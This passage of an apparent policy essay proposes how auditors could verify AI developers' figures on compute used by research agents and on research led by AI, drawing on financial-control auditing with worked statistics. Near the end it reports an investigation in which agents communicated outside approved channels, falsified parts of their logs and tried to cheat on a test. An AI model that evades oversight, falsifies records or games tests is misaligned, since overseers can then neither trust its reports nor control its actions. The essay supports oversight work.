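The reconciliation starts from the total chip-hours available, a number that is hard to fake. In a quarter of 91 days, 250,000 chips can supply 250,000 × 24 × 91 = 546 million chip-hours. If the log contains 500 million, the other 46 million should be idle time or repairs. If maintenance and idle-time records explain only 20 million, the remaining 26 million, more than twice the material amount, may be work that nobody logged.

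But a bill shows only the total hours the developer used, so it still matches the developer's records if an agent's hours are misclassified as customer use. The software company's revenue reconciliation had the same weakness. The re-tagging is therefore the more important control for this figure.

The auditor also has to choose where each test begins. To check that a recorded activity occurred, the auditor picks a job from the log and looks for evidence that it ran. This can't reveal jobs missing from the log, so a test of completeness has to start from another record, such as a cloud bill or a safety monitor's log. According to Mint, every action by the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. An auditor could pick agents from that monitor's log and look for their hours in the compute record, although agents on other platforms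 might need a different source.

An auditor who suspects that a developer wants a low figure should spend more time looking for agent hours recorded under other categories than checking the hours already counted. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation because they fear government intervention. If the developer instead wants a high figure to impress investors, the auditor should spend more time checking the hours already counted.

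### Controls over the share of research that AI leads

The same four claims apply to research tasks, but the controls depend more on people's judgment.

| Claim | What could go wrong | Key control | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity occurred | An agent reports the results of an experiment it never ran | Employees link every listed task to an experiment log or a code change | Open the linked records for a sample of tasks |
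| The record is complete | Two researchers solve a problem in conversation and write nothing down | Team leaders compare the task list with project plans every month | Pick items from project plans and look for them in the task list |
| The category and period are right | A rater credits AI with a researcher's idea, or counts June's work in July | Two people rate each sampled task separately, and a third settles disagreements | Have independent raters score some of the tasks again |
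| The measurement is correct | Managers choose how much each type of task counts after seeing the ratings | A committee fixes the sample and the weights before anyone rates a task | Recalculate the share from the ratings and the approved weights |

Completeness is a particular problem because AI systems leave more records than people do. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents' logs can make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. A task list compiled from written records may therefore include nearly everything the agents did but miss some of what the researchers did. Suppose AI led 300 tasks in a quarter and people led 900. If the list contains all 300 AI-led tasks but only 700 of the human-led ones, the developer will report that AI led 30% of its research, when the true share was 25%.

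The developer could ask researchers who led each task, but their answers would be weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report, points to METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

Independent re-rating provides better evidence, but the result can be difficult to interpret. Suppose the auditor's raters score 200 tasks without seeing the developer's ratings. The developer rated 60 of them as AI-led, the auditor's raters choose 50, and 40 tasks are on both lists. The two sides disagree about 30 tasks and agree on only 40 of the 70 that either rated as AI-led, even though their overall shares, 30% and 25%, are fairly close.

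They agree on 170 of the 200 tasks, or 85%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If both sides had assigned their ratings at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 60% of tasks (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63

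A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. No one has decided what value is good enough for this purpose.

Two people who disagree about a compute job can usually look up who started and approved it, but for a research task there may be no further records to check. The auditor could have two independent raters score the same tasks and compare their scores. If the raters disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the developer, the developer's employees probably did their jobs properly and the scoring rules are too vague.

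The developer could make the rules stricter, for example by not counting a task as AI-led if a researcher corrected the AI's approach more than once. Raters would then agree more often, but the figure would partly measure how often researchers intervene rather than who led the work.

Outsiders could also help with the monthly re-rating. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor key figures such as its automation index, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If those evaluators also did the re-rating, a different firm would have to audit it.

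### Changes to the definitions

A developer can change either figure without changing its research. Suppose its agents use 75 million of the 500 million hours, or 15%. Managers then decide to count the hours as evaluation when an agent starts a test of a new model. If those tests use 15 million hours, the reported share falls to 12%.

The change may be sensible, so the control should allow it, but an employee who wants to change a rule could have to give a written reason and get approval from someone whose pay and reputation don't depend on the figure. The developer would then publish the figure under both the old and new rules for one quarter, so readers could see how much of the fall came from the new definition.

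To test this control, the auditor can compare the approvals with the software's history of changes to the rules. A change without an approval is a control failure. The auditor should also check the dates, because a change that managers approved the day after they saw a draft of the figure needs a better explanation than one they had planned for months. Senior managers could still pressure the person who approves changes, so the board's audit committee should see the list too.

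### A hypothetical error in the compute share

Suppose the hypothetical developer reports that research agents used 60 million of its 500 million accelerator-hours, or 12%. The auditor re-tags a sample of the other 440 million hours and finds that 8% of them belonged to research agents under the developer's own rule. If the 60 million hours already counted are correct, the true share is:

60 million + (8% × 440 million) = 60 million + 35.2 million = 95.2 million hours

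95.2 million ÷ 500 million ≈ 19%

The 8% has to be a share of hours, not of jobs. Most jobs on a cluster may be small tests that use a few hours each, while a handful use hundreds of thousands. The auditor therefore picks hours at random and re-tags the job each one belongs to, because a random sample of jobs would consist almost entirely of small ones. A job that used 10,000 hours is then 10,000 times as likely to enter the sample as a job that used one.

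If the auditor picks 400 hours and finds that 32 belong to research agents, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 11%. The true share of compute is then probably between 17% and 22%. That range is too wide for the auditor to give the developer an exact figure to publish, but even the low end is five percentage points above the reported 12%.

The auditor should also re-tag some of the 60 million hours, because hours can be wrongly included as well as wrongly left out. If a tenth of the 60 million belonged elsewhere, the true total would be 54 million + 35.2 million = 89.2 million hours, or about 18%.

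### Is the error a material weakness?

The gap of seven percentage points is more than three times the materiality threshold, and the developer's controls missed it. Under the PCAOB's rules for financial reporting, that would be a strong sign of a material weakness. The auditor still has to answer two questions before reaching the same conclusion here.

First, the auditor has to separate errors from disagreements about the rule. Suppose 25 million of the 35 million missing hours are plainly an error, because they come from agents that used the customer service and the software counted them as customers. The other 10 million come from experiments that agents started after an engineer approved several hundred with a single click. The rule requires a person's approval but doesn't specify whether a click like that is enough. If the auditor leaves out the disputed hours, the share is 85 million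 ÷ 500 million = 17%, which is still materially different from 12%. If all 35 million hours were disputed, the auditor could conclude that the rule was badly written, but not that 19% was the right answer.

Second, the developer might have a compensating control, such as estimating agents' compute from the number of agents running. If 40,000 agents run at any one time and each keeps one chip busy on average, they should use about 87 million hours in a quarter, which is 27 million more than the reported 60 million. If the developer made this comparison before publishing and investigated every gap above 10 million hours, the faulty tagging might not be a material weakness. But in this example the developer published 12%, so either nobody made the comparison or nobody followed it up.

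The auditor could find a material weakness even if the published 12% were correct. Suppose the developer leaves out the same 35.2 million research-agent hours but also wrongly includes 35.2 million hours that its engineers spent testing a customer product. The two errors cancel out, so the reported total of 60 million hours and the 12% share are still correct.

The developer's procedures don't ensure that the errors cancel out. If the product tests end next quarter and those chips are used for ordinary training, the developer will report 24.8 million hours, or 5%, while research agents still use 12%. That possibility makes the faulty tagging a material weakness, even though an auditor who checked only the first-quarter total would have found nothing wrong.

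### When AI systems classify the records

No team of employees could read millions of job logs, so developers will probably have AI systems do much of the classifying, as Anthropic already does for its automation index. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (February 2026) comes closest to a set of criteria for controlling this kind of work. Its five authors include employees of EY and of Meta, which is itself an AI developer. It applies the seventeen COSO principles to generative AI and advises companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence, because such systems can give wrong answers that sound confident.

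The guidance distinguishes relying on AI from merely using it. In financial reporting, COSO considers managers to be relying on AI when its output is part of their evidence that a control works. For example, a manager relies on AI if it matches accounting entries to documents and the manager approves the matches after checking only the AI's output. The company should then record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence for someone to check the control. A developer that replaced its classifier in May and deleted the old prompt would fail this test, because the auditor could not find out how the old classifier had classified April's jobs.

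In COSO's looser example of non-reliance, an employee repeats the matching for all items "or a sample" and documents the result. Checking a sample is not enough for an automation index, because if employees re-rate 300 of 15,000 tasks, 98% of the ratings still come only from AI. An auditor would do better to treat the index as relying on AI and ask for the fuller evidence.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. In the hypothetical compute example, the classifier put 35.2 million of 500 million hours in the wrong category, so it classified about 93% of the hours correctly. But it found only 60 million of the 95.2 million hours that research agents used, or 63%. This share, called recall, matters more here because research agents use a minority of the compute. COSO describes a similar problem at a legal department whose AI tool found contract clauses accurately in clean documents but did much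 worse on scanned faxes. An auditor should therefore test the classifier separately on the jobs it is most likely to get wrong, such as those that agents start.

COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of independent AI models. To apply this to its automation index, a developer would have to decide which models count as independent. Two Claude models may share the same mistakes, particularly when they judge another Claude model's work. A competitor's model would be more independent, but the developer would have to give it confidential research records. Human raters avoid both problems but can check far fewer tasks.

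Changes to the classifier need the same approval as changes to the definitions. In one of COSO's examples, a company retrains a model that monitors expenses, and employees must compare it with the old version before using it. An AI developer could do the same with the classifier that rates its tasks. If the old version classifies 26% of a set of tasks as AI-led and the new one classifies 31% of them that way, the change of classifier would account for five percentage points of any reported increase. COSO also recommends that the people who configure an AI system not be the ones who approve its outputs. At an AI developer, that means the research team should not both build the classifier and sign off on the ratings of its own work.

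FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* describes a framework, developed by senior accountants at large companies, for testing an AI system's results instead of auditing its inner workings. This is practical when someone can establish the right result. An accountant can check whether an invoice matches an order, and an engineer can create 200 test jobs whose purpose is known in advance and see how the classifier labels them. But nobody can create research tasks for which it is equally certain who led them. The best substitute is a set of tasks on which several experts agree, but these will tend to be the easy cases.

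### The missing criteria

The auditor needs one set of criteria for the controls and another for the figures. COSO's framework and its new guidance supply many of the criteria for the controls. COSO wrote the guidance for companies that use AI in their business, not for developers measuring how much of their research AI does, but its advice on ownership, approvals, sampling and record-keeping applies to both.

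COSO can't supply the second kind. It asks companies to define clear objectives for each use of AI, but it doesn't define a research agent or a research task. A developer could follow all seventeen principles while defining "research agent" so narrowly that almost no compute counted, and its controls would then reliably produce a figure of little use to readers.

Some of the missing definitions already exist in draft. Epoch AI's scale provides levels of automation. Chan and colleagues provide categories of compute, but warn that comparing companies could be misleading without standard ways of measuring. A usable standard would also have to settle how to count mixed jobs, how much weight to give each task, and how large an error must be to count as material.

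The standard would also need a rule for doubtful cases. According to Business Today, Anthropic describes its figures for the share of compute that goes to safety work as conservative estimates, which presumably means low ones. For research agents, a regulator worried about automation would probably consider a high estimate conservative, while an investor worried about exaggerated claims would prefer a low one. Unless the standard specifies whether to count doubtful hours, one careful developer could include them and another could exclude them.

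Until such a standard exists, a developer could publish its own definitions and hire an auditor to judge its controls against them. Readers would then know what the 12% meant, but could not compare it with another developer's figure. They would also have to decide for themselves whether the definitions were reasonable.

COSO expects companies to judge AI systems increasingly by whether several measures, such as accuracy and bias, stay within acceptable ranges, which also makes a pass-or-fail opinion harder to give. An auditor could still reach a single conclusion by deriving the acceptable range from the materiality threshold. If research agents use about 95 million hours and an error of 10 million is material, a classifier that misses more than about a tenth of those hours is not good enough by itself. This method prevents the developer from choosing an easy target only if someone else has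 approved the threshold.

### What the opinion could say

For the compute share, a clean opinion might read as follows.

> In our opinion, the company maintained, in all material respects, effective controls over its reported share of compute used by research agents from 1 April to 30 June. We judged the controls against COSO's framework and version 3 of the company's published definitions. We did not audit the reported share of 12% and give no opinion on it.

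This wording differs from a Section 404 opinion in two ways. It covers the whole quarter instead of a single day, because no separate audit of the figures would make up for a control that failed in April and worked again by June. It also names the version of the definitions, so readers can tell whether the developer has changed them since the last report.

In the hypothetical case, the auditor would have to give an adverse opinion and explain why.

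> In our opinion, the company did not maintain effective controls over its reported share of compute used by research agents from 1 April to 30 June, because of a material weakness. The company's software counted some research agents as customers, and its monthly checks did not find the error. Our sample suggests that research agents used between 17% and 22% of the company's compute, compared with the reported 12%. We did not audit the share itself.

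The auditor should include the range even without giving an opinion on the figure. A reader who learned only that the controls were ineffective might assume the true share was 13% or 40%.

For research tasks, the auditor could probably support only a narrower conclusion.

> In our opinion, the company followed its published procedure for rating research tasks, in all material respects, from 1 April to 30 June. Independent raters agreed with the company's ratings on 85% of the tasks they examined. We give no opinion on whether AI led 30% of the company's research tasks.

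The opinion should include the level of agreement between raters so readers can see how much the 30% figure depends on who does the rating. Otherwise, they might take a clean opinion on the procedure as support for the figure.

The developer may want to keep some of the auditor's findings secret, because a description of a material weakness could reveal how the company organizes its clusters or what its agents work on. Anthropic faced this problem with METR's assessment of its research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

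In that assessment, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An auditor's contract could guarantee the same rights and bar the developer from redacting the conclusion, the definitions or the existence of a material weakness.

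## Would auditing the process be more feasible than auditing the figures?

For compute allocation, auditing a developer's controls would be only somewhat easier than auditing its figures, because the auditor needs most of the same records for both. The difference is larger for research automation, where the figures may be impossible to verify. However, readers would learn less from an audit of the controls than from an audit of the figures.

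| | Compute: controls | Compute: figures | Research automation: controls | Research automation: figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | COSO's framework and the developer's definitions | The developer's definitions | COSO's framework, for records and approvals | Draft scales that raters apply differently |
| Evidence | Reconciliations, approvals and re-tagged jobs | Logs, bills and more re-tagged jobs | Records of who rated what, and when | Often too little to settle who led a task |
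| Secrecy | Auditor sees job records, and the opinion can omit the share | Auditor sees the same records and confirms the share | Auditor reads research records, and the opinion can omit the share | Auditor reads the same records and confirms the share |
| Skills and time | Auditors and cluster engineers, probably for months | The same people, for perhaps six weeks more | Auditors and AI researchers, probably for months | Unclear, because more work may not settle disagreements |
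| What readers learn | Whether the controls would catch a large error | Whether the share is right | Whether staff followed the procedure | How much research AI leads, if raters agree |

### Compute allocation

A developer can supply its own definitions for either kind of audit, so the lack of an industry standard doesn't rule out auditing the figures. For example, an auditor could conclude that research agents used 19% of the developer's compute under version 3 of its definitions. Only comparisons between developers need a shared standard. Comparing capital shares should be easier because, as Chan and colleagues note, tax authorities already have standard definitions of R&D spending. Those definitions separate research from other spending, but they don't distinguish agents' work from people's.

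The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and how it is divided between training and inference, among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. Readers want a finer split, since research agents and customers both use inference.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They call compute accounting technically challenging, and expect auditors at the lower levels of their four-level assurance scale to take developers' claims about compute largely on trust. Auditors would receive compute allocation records from the second level upward. In a second-level audit, which would last months, they would still assume that their samples were representative and that the developer wasn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a hidden training run. This limitation applies as much to an audit of controls as to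 an audit of figures. Catching major hidden runs would require the third level, which involves years of continuous monitoring and cryptographic evidence of where the records came from.

The same plan roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. Those audits would cover safety and security in general, so one limited to compute might cost less.

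Once an auditor has tested the controls, the figures audit adds fairly little work. For the hypothetical developer whose agents used about 19% of its compute, the auditor might want an estimate accurate to within two percentage points, at 95% confidence. The number of randomly chosen hours to re-tag is:

1.96² × 0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,480

If each hour takes ten minutes to check, the job takes about 250 working hours, or six weeks for one person. This assumes the log is complete, which the auditor has to test for a controls audit anyway.

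Publishing the share of computing power that goes to research agents is a bigger obstacle than calculating it. If competitors know that the developer has 250,000 chips, they can work out from a share of 19% that research agents use the equivalent of about 47,500, provided few chips sit idle. A controls opinion can leave out the share, but then a government that planned to inspect any developer above 15% would not know whether to inspect this one.

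### Research automation

More work makes a compute figure more accurate, but it may not do the same for a figure on research automation. Suppose three careful raters score the same 200 research tasks and conclude that AI led 22%, 27% and 33% of them. A different random sample could move each result by about six percentage points either way. Rating 15,000 tasks would cut that margin to less than one point, but the highest and lowest results might still be eleven points apart. An auditor could publish the range but couldn't tell readers which figure was right.

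A controls auditor asks easier questions, such as whether two people rated each task separately and whether anyone changed a rating after seeing the total. The auditor can answer these from the developer's records, even if the raters never agree.

An auditor of either the process or the figures would have to read some of the developer's research messages and experiment logs, which may reveal its plans. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, where "clean teams" study confidential information but stay out of decisions in which knowing it would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices on monitored devices. These precautions are especially important if few people have the skills for the work, because someone who has read one developer's plans might audit its competitor a few months later.

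METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an idea of the labor involved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 agent logs. Most logs were too long for people to read in full, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents doing the analysis made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and one initially missed a large amount of data. An auditor could sample the research done in a quarter, but would still have to check the work of any AI tools that read the sample.

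Records that are easier to count provide only a rough check on the ratings. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the number of researchers, which personnel records show, because automation could let a smaller team do the same work. But they warn that headcount could rise while AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.

Even an accurate figure for the share of research tasks done by AI could mislead readers. AI might do almost every task while people still choose the research direction, and that one human task might limit how fast the developer progresses. If AI then took over that choice, progress could accelerate sharply while the published share barely changed. A controls auditor who tested whether people really approve new research directions might notice the change.

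### The case for starting with the process

For compute, a controls audit mostly doesn't have to wait for agreed definitions, because the developer can write its own rule, but that rule has to be precise. If a developer counts tasks to which AI "contributed substantially" and never explains the phrase, nobody can identify an error, so nobody can judge whether the controls would catch one.

Some controls don't depend on the definition. An auditor can test whether agents' logs are complete, whether employees can delete them, and who approves changes to the rating rules. For research automation, an opinion limited to those controls would be more defensible than a conclusion that the controls as a whole were "effective".

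The second argument for auditing the process is that it protects secrecy, because a controls opinion needn't disclose the developer's numbers. But the auditor still has to see them, since re-tagging a job means opening its records. Software may eventually let auditors test data without seeing it directly. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems outside production.

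A figures audit can protect secrets too, because the auditor could give the exact share to a regulator and tell the public only that it was below 15%. Secrecy is therefore not a reason to avoid checking the figures. However, the regulator would need people who could interpret the share, and IFP, a Washington think tank, considers policymakers poorly equipped to measure research automation.

The most convincing argument is that a controls audit makes the developer keep records that a later figures audit will need. Suppose a developer deletes its job logs after 90 days, and a standards body defines "research agent" two years from now. No one could then apply the new definition to this year's compute. If the developer had kept a record of who started and approved each job, what it ran and how many chip-hours it used, an auditor could reclassify the old jobs. The developer would have to keep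 the underlying records as well as the totals, because totals calculated under one definition are little use under another.

### Incomplete records and understated automation

An AI developer may prefer to underreport automation, and omitted activity is harder to detect than invented activity. The bias may also begin below management. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may understate how much AI contributed to important decisions to protect their own reputations. Two careful raters could then agree on the wrong answer because they relied on the same misleading forms.

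The agents themselves can also leave gaps in their records. METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, communicated outside approved channels. To find out how much of the activity its logs covered, METR randomly selected 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the action that had produced each one, which is essentially how an auditor tests for completeness.

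METR estimated that it had logs of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel they used. Most of the logs were missing some activity, partly for technical reasons, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. METR found no sign that agents had successfully deleted or rewritten their logs afterward, but couldn't rule it out. It got this coverage only after it pointed out gaps in an earlier set of logs and OpenAI supplied a broader one.

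These agents were trying to cheat on a test, so logs of ordinary research may have smaller gaps. Still, an auditor can't assume a log is complete just because software created it. The developer should store logs where agents can't change them, and the auditor should test that restriction by trying to bypass it.

Compute records are less vulnerable because an agent can't run without using a chip. If compute records show 95 million hours of agent activity and the agents' logs account for only 86 million, the auditor knows that about a tenth of the activity is missing from the logs. But the auditor still doesn't know what the agents did in those hours, which a rater needs to know.

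### Override, changing methods and misplaced trust

Senior managers could also override the controls, for example by telling engineers to tag a large agent project as customer testing. Override is a more serious problem for research automation than for total compute, because a cloud provider can confirm how many chips a developer rented but no outsider can confirm who led a research project. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and say auditors should draw negative conclusions if a developer withholds access without a good reason. The channels would help only if an employee speaks up, and the rule on withheld access only if the auditor knows what to ask for.

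Developers also change their methods faster than an annual auditor can follow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. Each new model might come with different agents, and the developer might also use it to classify jobs. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

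An accurate compute share for April to June stays accurate but reveals little about July. An opinion on the controls can support July's figure too, but only if those controls are still working. Brundage and colleagues propose annual or semiannual reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after major events, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They would also attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an opinion on a developer's controls could lapse if the developer replaced its classifier without comparing the old and new versions.

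Readers may also take a clean opinion on the controls as support for the share itself. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which an accurate finding about one part of a company misleads people about the whole. Careful wording helps, but a news story may leave out the auditor's disclaimer. In one small study of companies that restated their accounts, 66% had received clean Section 404 opinions on their controls, even though their auditors had also checked the figures. A clean opinion would deserve more caution at an AI developer whose figures nobody had checked. The developer should have to print "unaudited" beside the share wherever it mentions the opinion.

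### Staging the audits

Several published plans contain parts of a solution. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes personal certification by executives, independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. It mainly addresses developers' claims about what their models can do and whether they are safe to release. The Illinois law requires an auditor to assess a developer's internal controls and governance processes each year, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). That audit covers compliance with a safety law, so the auditor might not test the controls over a compute share. IFP wants developers to publish information about research automation, and government and industry to build a data center whose use outsiders can fully verify.

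None of these plans sets out stages for auditing compute and automation records. A simple first stage would be management's own assessment, as in Section 404(a). An internal audit team could test the controls and report directly to the board, and executives could sign the result. No secrets would leave the company, and the work would reveal basic gaps such as unlogged clusters. But if managers wanted to understate automation, outsiders would have no independent check on the company's figure. This design makes more sense as preparation for an outside audit than as a substitute for one.

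A regulator could instead require a controls audit first and a figures audit later. In the first year, the developer would publish its definitions and management's assessment. An auditor would report on the controls in the second year and on the figures in the fourth, when two years of tested records would be available.

The last stage, auditing the figures, might never happen, just as auditor attestation never took effect for the smallest public companies. A regulator could reduce that risk by setting the date at the start, so that delaying the audit would require a new decision. For research automation, a fixed date might not be realistic, because two more years of records won't necessarily make raters agree.

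The design that best fits the evidence would, from the beginning, have an auditor examine both the controls and the figures for compute, but only the procedure for research automation. The developer would publish the range of results from independent raters beside its own automation figure, marked as unaudited. Chan and colleagues also suggest that developers could hire outside organizations to collect some of the data using standard methods. For example, an outside group might ask researchers at several developers the same questions. That would make the answers more comparable and give managers less influence over them, but the data would still consist of researchers' opinions.

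This approach would also affect which figures governments could use in rules. IFP proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and encouraging developers to redirect resources when they cross one. If a threshold depended on the share of compute that research agents use, an auditor could often determine whether a developer had crossed it. If it depended on the share of research that AI leads, a developer at 27% and a regulator with a 25% limit could argue indefinitely about the ratings. However, compute is a less direct measure of automation, so a government that chose it would have a figure it could check but a less relevant one.
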